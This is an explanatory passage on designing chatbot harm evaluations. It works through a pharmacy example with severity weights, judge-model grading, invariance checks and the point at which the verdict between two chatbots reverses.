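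The teenage mental health example also shows why an evaluation has to state its claim first. For suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated potential harm is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's, but both models gave inadequate answers in 12.5% of cases. The gap mostly reflects usage, since the researchers assumed a 59% share of users for ChatGPT and 3% for Claude. The estimate could help a health agency decide where to act first, but it doesn't show that one model gives much worse answers.

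### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a pharmacy wants to know whether a new chatbot is safer than its old one. The claim to test is that a customer who asks the new chatbot about a medicine faces less expected harm. An outcome is one conversation with an ordinary customer, so the test excludes the repeated attempts an attacker might make.

The evaluator lists four changes that shouldn't matter:

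- multiplying all the severity values by the same positive number
- swapping the names of the chatbots in the instructions to the judge
- splitting a topic into smaller ones
- rewording questions in ways that pharmacists agree keep the meaning

Changing how much worse a fatal mistake is than a minor one should matter, and so should inserting lethal advice into the transcripts.

The evaluator weights each topic by its share of real customers' questions and sets the severity of a harmless answer at zero. A judge model then grades 1,000 conversations with each chatbot, and pharmacists regrade a sample from each to check that the judge's errors are similar across chatbots.

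| Worst harm in the conversation | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 60 | 20 |
| Serious | 20 | 10 |
| Potentially fatal | 2 | 5 |

Splitting questions about doses into adults' and children's doses changes nothing, because the two parts share the original topic's weight. Swapping names and rewording questions change the averages slightly but not their order. Inserting lethal advice into either chatbot's transcripts raises that chatbot's expected harm, as it should.

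The new chatbot has fewer harmful conversations in total but more potentially fatal ones, so neither chatbot dominates the other, and the spacing of the severity levels determines the verdict. In the next table, a minor harm counts as one unit.

| Severity of minor, serious and potentially fatal harm | Old chatbot, per 1,000 conversations | New chatbot, per 1,000 conversations | Safer chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
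| 1, 2, 3 | 106 | 55 | New |
| 1, 4, 10 | 160 | 110 | New |
| 1, 4, 50 | 240 | 310 | Old |
| 1, 4, 500 | 1,140 | 2,560 | Old |

The old chatbot's expected harm minus the new one's is

40 × minor + 10 × serious − 3 × potentially fatal

If a serious harm counts as 4 minor ones, the verdict reverses when a potentially fatal harm counts as about 27. The evaluator therefore asks several pharmacists how many customers with a minor harm would be as bad as one with a serious or potentially fatal harm. Their answers range from 3 to 6 for a serious harm and from 50 to 500 for a potentially fatal one. Even if a serious harm counts as 6, the verdict reverses at about 33, which is below the pharmacists' lowest answer of 50, so the old chatbot is safer over the whole range of their answers.

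However, this conclusion depends on a small difference, two potentially fatal conversations against five, that chance could easily produce. The evaluator therefore runs another 50,000 conversations with each chatbot. If the shares stay the same, sampling error can no longer plausibly raise the reversal point to 50, the pharmacists' lowest value.

The pharmacy can now report that the new chatbot has fewer than half as many harmful conversations as the old one, but that the old one is safer if a potentially fatal harm is at least 50 times as bad as a minor one. It should also publish the counts and the reversal point, so that a reader who thinks a potentially fatal harm is only 20 times as bad can see that the new chatbot is safer by that standard.
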